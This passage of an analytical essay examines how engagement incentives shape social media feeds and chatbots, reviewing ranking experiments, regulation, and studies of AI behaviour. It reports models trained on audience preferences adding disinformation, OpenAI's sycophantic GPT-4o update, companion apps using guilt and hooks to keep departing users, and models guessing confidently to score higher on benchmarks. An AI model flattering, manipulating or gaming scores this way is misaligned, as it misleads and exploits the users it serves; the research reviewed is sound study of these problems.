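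Hostile posts can therefore polarise people, and Milli and colleagues found more of them in Twitter's engagement-ranked feed than in the chronological one. But when Gauthier and colleagues tested the ranking as a whole, they did not find that it polarised users. The extra hostility may have been too slight to matter over seven weeks, or the extra entertainment in the algorithmic feed may have offset it. The 2019 paper's claim, "may increase political polarisation", remains possible but unproven, and hostile content is a more promising target for a redesign than the ranking as a whole.

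### Can platforms afford to change?

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of such redesigns, which ran from September 2024 to February 2025. The researchers tested five ranking algorithms, three chosen from a competition they held and two of their own. A browser extension applied one of the five, or none, to the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people. One algorithm moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up and insults and outrage down. Another added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum.

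Across the five algorithms combined, affective polarisation fell by 0.03 standard deviations. On the feeling thermometer, the gap between people's ratings of their own side and the other shrank by 1.5 degrees, which would undo about two and a half years of the long-run rise in the United States. The evidence is not very strong, because polarisation was one of ten planned outcomes and the result was only just statistically significant. The estimates for all five algorithms were in the same direction, but the researchers compared them with the same control group, so they provide less support than five independent results would. But the extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones, so the full effect of such a change could be larger.

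The effect on use depended on the platform:

| Platform | Change in active time per day |
|---|---|
| Facebook | −0.37 minutes |
| Reddit | −0.20 minutes |
| X | +0.32 minutes |

The pattern on Facebook is what one would expect if the company had already tuned its feed to hold attention, because almost any change would then make the feed hold less of it. If these participants used Facebook about as much as those in the toxic-content experiment, who averaged 14 minutes a day, the loss was under 3%. A company that launches changes based on A/B tests might well reject a change that caused even this small loss.

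The result for X is more surprising, because X could apparently have had a feed that was less polarising and used more. Maximising time on the site therefore doesn't explain why X kept its ranking. X might have been optimising something else, such as replies, or might not have found the better option. This fits Bier's later account, in which X cut ragebait by changing how it weighted predicted replies.

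Users of the new feeds reported slightly fewer positive experiences, by 0.04 standard deviations, mainly because of the algorithm that added news and one that showed posts contradicting political stereotypes. The algorithm that promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage reduced polarisation by 0.04 standard deviations without a significant fall in positive experiences, so it is perhaps the best candidate for a platform to try.

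Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026), in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, reached a more optimistic conclusion on Bluesky, a platform that lets outsiders build their own feeds. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, 2,000 users saw an engagement-ranked feed, a chronological feed, or a redesigned feed that limited the influence of the most extreme and prolific accounts. According to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, the engagement-ranked feed showed roughly 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Its users came to think their network was more hostile to the other party, but they did not post, like or share differently. After the election, users of the redesigned feed said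 they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement-ranked feed did.

In Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), Brady says that the new algorithm did not bore people into leaving, and that the trade-off between removing divisive content and keeping engagement "may be overstated". The experiment can't support the first claim, because its instructions required participants to log in twice a day and to post, like, share or comment at least three times a week. A bored participant had to keep coming back or leave the study. The finding about enjoyment is better evidence, though it doesn't measure use.

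These studies provide fairly good evidence that engagement ranking increases use, and so advertising income, which gives a company a reason to keep it. They don't establish that a company would close without it, because none of them observed a company failing or surviving. They changed the feeds of a few hundred or a few thousand people for up to six months, while everyone else on the platform, including the people who write the posts, carried on as before. Bluesky opens on a chronological feed by default and had over 5 million registered users by February 2024, though that figure doesn't measure revenue.

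### How law changed the payoff

By late 2026, regulators and courts had begun to make engagement more expensive for platforms. In November the European Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's feed breaches EU law by leading users down "rabbit holes" of similar videos, having already objected to features such as infinite scroll in February. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users say they want instead of how long they watch, and could fine it up to 6% of its annual revenue. TikTok disputes the finding. A proposed EU law would also stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. In Los Angeles, a jury held Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. Law360's *Meta, YouTube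 Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that a judge refused to overturn the verdict and that both companies have since appealed. In August Meta settled similar claims by 47 states. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the cost at up to $17.1 billion and quotes a campaigner who credits the deal partly to legislation pending in California. That sum is about 8.5% of Meta's 2025 revenue. Some observers quoted in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) doubt that the settlement's terms would survive a constitutional challenge if a state law imposed them. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) describes the term that bears most directly on the feed, a "hard cap" on children's daily use. Once a child reaches the cap, Meta can earn nothing more from their feed that day.

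## Do the same incentives shape language models and chatbots?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT writes answers rather than ranking a feed. It runs on a large language model, a program that developers first train to predict text and then train further to give good answers. In this second stage, the model answers questions, one or more reward signals score the answers, and the training adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If users' ratings are among the signals, the model will produce more of whatever users rate highly.

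The weights of these signals matter, much as they do in a feed. In a hypothetical example, someone asks whether to quit their job. A candid answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for user approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy has weight 1 and approval 0.2, the candid answer scores higher, at 1.0 to 0.78. If approval also has weight 1, the flattering answer scores higher, at 1.5 to 1.4.

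Commercial success can also affect a model through A/B tests of new versions. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that such tests might favour a model that teaches people less in each session so that they return more often. But according to the post, this probably hasn't shaped models much so far, because each test supplies only one bit of information, which is whether to launch the update. Training on ratings supplies far more information. A business can also train a model on whatever wins it customers.

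### Training a model to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated this kind of competition with two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have 8 billion parameters each. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles, with instructions to stay faithful to the source. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 characters, who compared two messages, gave their thoughts and picked one.

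El and Zou compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to write more like whichever of two messages most of the audience preferred, and discards the other. Text feedback does the same, and also trains the model to predict what each audience member thought of both messages.

After training with text feedback, Qwen's messages beat those of the untrained Qwen in 50.5% of comparisons for sales, 53.0% for elections and 57.5% for social media, where 50% would be a tie. Llama's won 55.9%, 54.9% and 52.4%. El and Zou then used GPT-4o to check 1,024 messages per task for harmful content:

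| Share of messages flagged (%) | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Elections: populism | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

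Nine of the ten rates rose, and rejection fine-tuning moved all ten in the same directions. Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. Qwen's misrepresentation, for example, rose from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to 13. "Disinformation" here means only that a message contained figures missing from its source. In one example, a post put the death toll of a bombing at 80 when the article said at least 78.

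It is unclear whether the false claims won the audience over. Qwen's sales pitches became less honest but sold hardly any better, while Llama's posts became more popular and contained fewer invented figures. The paper's abstract makes the link look stronger than it is by pairing a 4.9% gain in votes, which comes from Llama, with 22.3% more disinformation, which comes from Qwen.

El and Zou checked one result with real people. They showed 38 respondents pairs of pitches for 49 products and asked which pitch would make them more likely to buy. One pitch in each pair came from the original Llama and the other from the version trained with text feedback. Respondents chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in simulation. This confirms that the trained model was more persuasive, at least for sales. However, the respondents could not compare the pitches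 with the product, whereas a real customer who finds that a "silicone" watch case is made of something else can return it and leave a bad review.

The simulated audience, which includes film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, is a weak point for the other tasks. When El and Zou replaced it with profiles listing age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city, populism and misrepresentation still rose on average, but election disinformation did not, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

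The experiment meets the test about who benefits, one of the three tests for a function set out earlier, since a seller or candidate gains from a more persuasive message. It also contains a feedback loop, because the training copies whichever messages win. But the false claims may be by-products of a more vivid style, and the experiment had no deployer who could have dropped them. Retraining the models with an audience that penalises false claims would show whether the models win as often without making them.

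### The GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and to the freshness of the training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

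None of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. Its automated tests looked good, and in a small A/B test users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. Two days after completing the release, it changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

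Companies rarely publish such a record of a decision, and this one is good evidence that users' approval led OpenAI to launch the update. It is harder to say whether OpenAI would drop sycophancy if it stopped benefiting the company. OpenAI withdrew a model that its test users had liked, so it cared about something besides their ratings, which could have been its users' welfare, its reputation or both. The withdrawal removed only the excessive sycophancy, and a milder form remained common across the industry.

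### Do users prefer to be flattered?

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from several companies and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had judged that the poster was in the wrong, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

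Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who got the endorsing version felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better and said they were 13% more likely to use the chatbot again.

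These experiments had no neutral chatbot, so participants may have disliked disapproval more than they liked flattery. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes two of the same researchers, added one. In that study, 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, all unlabelled, and chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, against the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one were more likely to praise its objectivity.

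In a three-week study of 1,364 people by the same team, participants who used the sycophantic chatbot continued to find it more helpful than those who used the neutral one found theirs. But they ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). As with engagement-ranked feeds, people can choose things that aren't good for them.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) found that people rated sycophantic versions of a chatbot no higher than the ordinary model. They compared ordinary GPT-5.4-mini with versions instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. About 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the four, and about 200 others used one to improve their emails. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version stayed accurate 81.9% of the time, the ordinary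 model 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. Yet people found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three.

Each study had only about 50 people per version, so Naveed and Fain could have missed a small advantage for the sycophantic versions. But if the result holds, a company would lose approval by making its chatbot more objective and gain little by making it more flattering. That would give companies a reason to keep their chatbots as sycophantic as they are, which fits what happened after GPT-4o.

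All these studies measured ratings, choices or intentions, and none tracked whether customers kept using or paying for a product. *Characterizing the spiral*, an article on delusions associated with AI, cites evidence from conversations that users tend to carry on talking when a chatbot endorses their delusions. This is only a correlation, since the most absorbed users may be the ones who draw such endorsements. Sycophancy therefore has an identifiable benefit for companies, but apart from OpenAI's account there is little evidence that they keep it for that reason.

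### Companions that don't want you to leave

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. Most earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so their makers have an interest in long conversations. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then said it was leaving.

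In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative. Some made the user feel guilty for leaving, some hinted at a secret, and some described the character physically holding the user back. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no such replies. It focuses on mental wellness, and its owner is a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social purpose.

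To find out whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. When the chatbot replied with an ordinary farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 more messages on average. When it said it wanted "to say one more thing" before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. All five manipulative replies the researchers tried kept people longer. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger at the chatbot accounted for some of the extra messages overall, but people did not stay because they enjoyed the replies.

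Manipulation can also drive customers away. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these farewells and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 46 after a neutral farewell, 70 after a plea not to abandon the chatbot and 74 after a reply in which it grabbed the user's arm. The average after "one more thing", the most effective hook, was 43, no higher than after the neutral farewell. However, people were judging a single exchange in an imaginary app.

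The companies plausibly benefit from these replies, but the study has no record of why they kept them. The contrast with Flourish is suggestive, but it is only one app and differs from the others in many ways. The rates also don't rise with advertising. Chai carried ads and had the lowest rate of the five, while Replika and Character.ai had no ads and were in the middle. Some of the clinginess may be a by-product of making the characters, many of them written by users, sound like devoted partners. A company's internal test results could settle the matter, as could a comparison of an app's replies before and after it changed its source of income.

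### Who pays for the chatbot?

Many subscribers pay a flat fee however long they chat, while the company pays for the computing power behind every answer, so longer chats can lose it money. This removes one motive for hooks like those of the companion apps, but subscribers who enjoy flattery may be more likely to renew. Business customers give a company a stronger reason to make its models accurate. An employer that buys a model to check contracts suffers when it makes mistakes, and may not care whether its staff find the model charming.

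Liability creates a similar incentive. A New York Times investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Character.ai and Chai have also been involved in legal disputes. Companies already restrict some uses of their models. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on their election task, OpenAI's system rejected the job as unsafe, although it accepted the sales and social media tasks.

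Advertising makes the economics of chatbots more like those of a feed. In January 2026, OpenAI said it would test ads in the free version of ChatGPT and in Go, a new $8-a-month subscription, but not in its more expensive plans (Willison, 2026). OpenAI's principles were that ads do not influence answers and that "we do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" (quoted in *Ads are coming to ChatGPT*, Reece, 2026). Reece doubted that this would last, because a company that earns money from ads finds it hard not to optimise for more of them. OpenAI reported in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that by late March it had seen no effect on its measures of consumer trust and was preparing to expand the trial to Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

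OpenAI's promise about time spent does not rule out pursuing other kinds of engagement. The Decoder reports that daily and weekly return rates had become ChatGPT's main measures of success. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and the company aimed to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A person who asks one short question every day counts fully towards that target. OpenAI could therefore keep its promise and still favour a model that people like returning to, and the studies of sycophancy suggest that such a model may be fairly agreeable.

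Researchers can also use the ads to test whether a new source of income changes a chatbot's behaviour, since OpenAI now has some plans with ads and some without. They could put the same questions to both kinds of plan, before and after ads reach a new country, and measure flattery, response length and attempts to prolong the conversation. If all plans run the same model, however, advertising might change behaviour on every plan at once, and only the comparison over time would reveal it.

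### Guessing for marks

Some persistent behaviour may have nothing to do with users' attention. Language models often state falsehoods confidently when they could answer "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces many such errors to the first stage of training. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from general patterns, so if the date is rare or missing in its training data, it will tend to produce a plausible but wrong one. The paper argues that these errors persist because of the benchmarks, or standard tests, that developers use to compare models. Most popular benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with even a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance.

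Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One answers "I don't know" to the rest and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 4 of the remaining 40 right and scores 64, so it ranks higher despite making 36 false statements. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in benchmarks and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. At a threshold of 75%, the deduction is 3 points, and a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − 3(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only if *p* is above 0.75. The guessing model would score 64 − 108 = −44, and the model that abstained would still score 60.

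This is a functional explanation in the sense used for feeds, with a benchmark score in place of engagement. The developer benefits from a high ranking, which attracts customers and investors. Kalai and colleagues show that the scoring rewards guesses, but they don't document developers choosing a model because it guessed more. Their proposal to penalise wrong answers on the main benchmarks would provide that missing evidence. If developers then released models that guessed less, the old scoring probably helped to sustain the guessing. If the guessing continued, a better explanation might be that users prefer a confident answer to none, which would make engagement the relevant incentive again.
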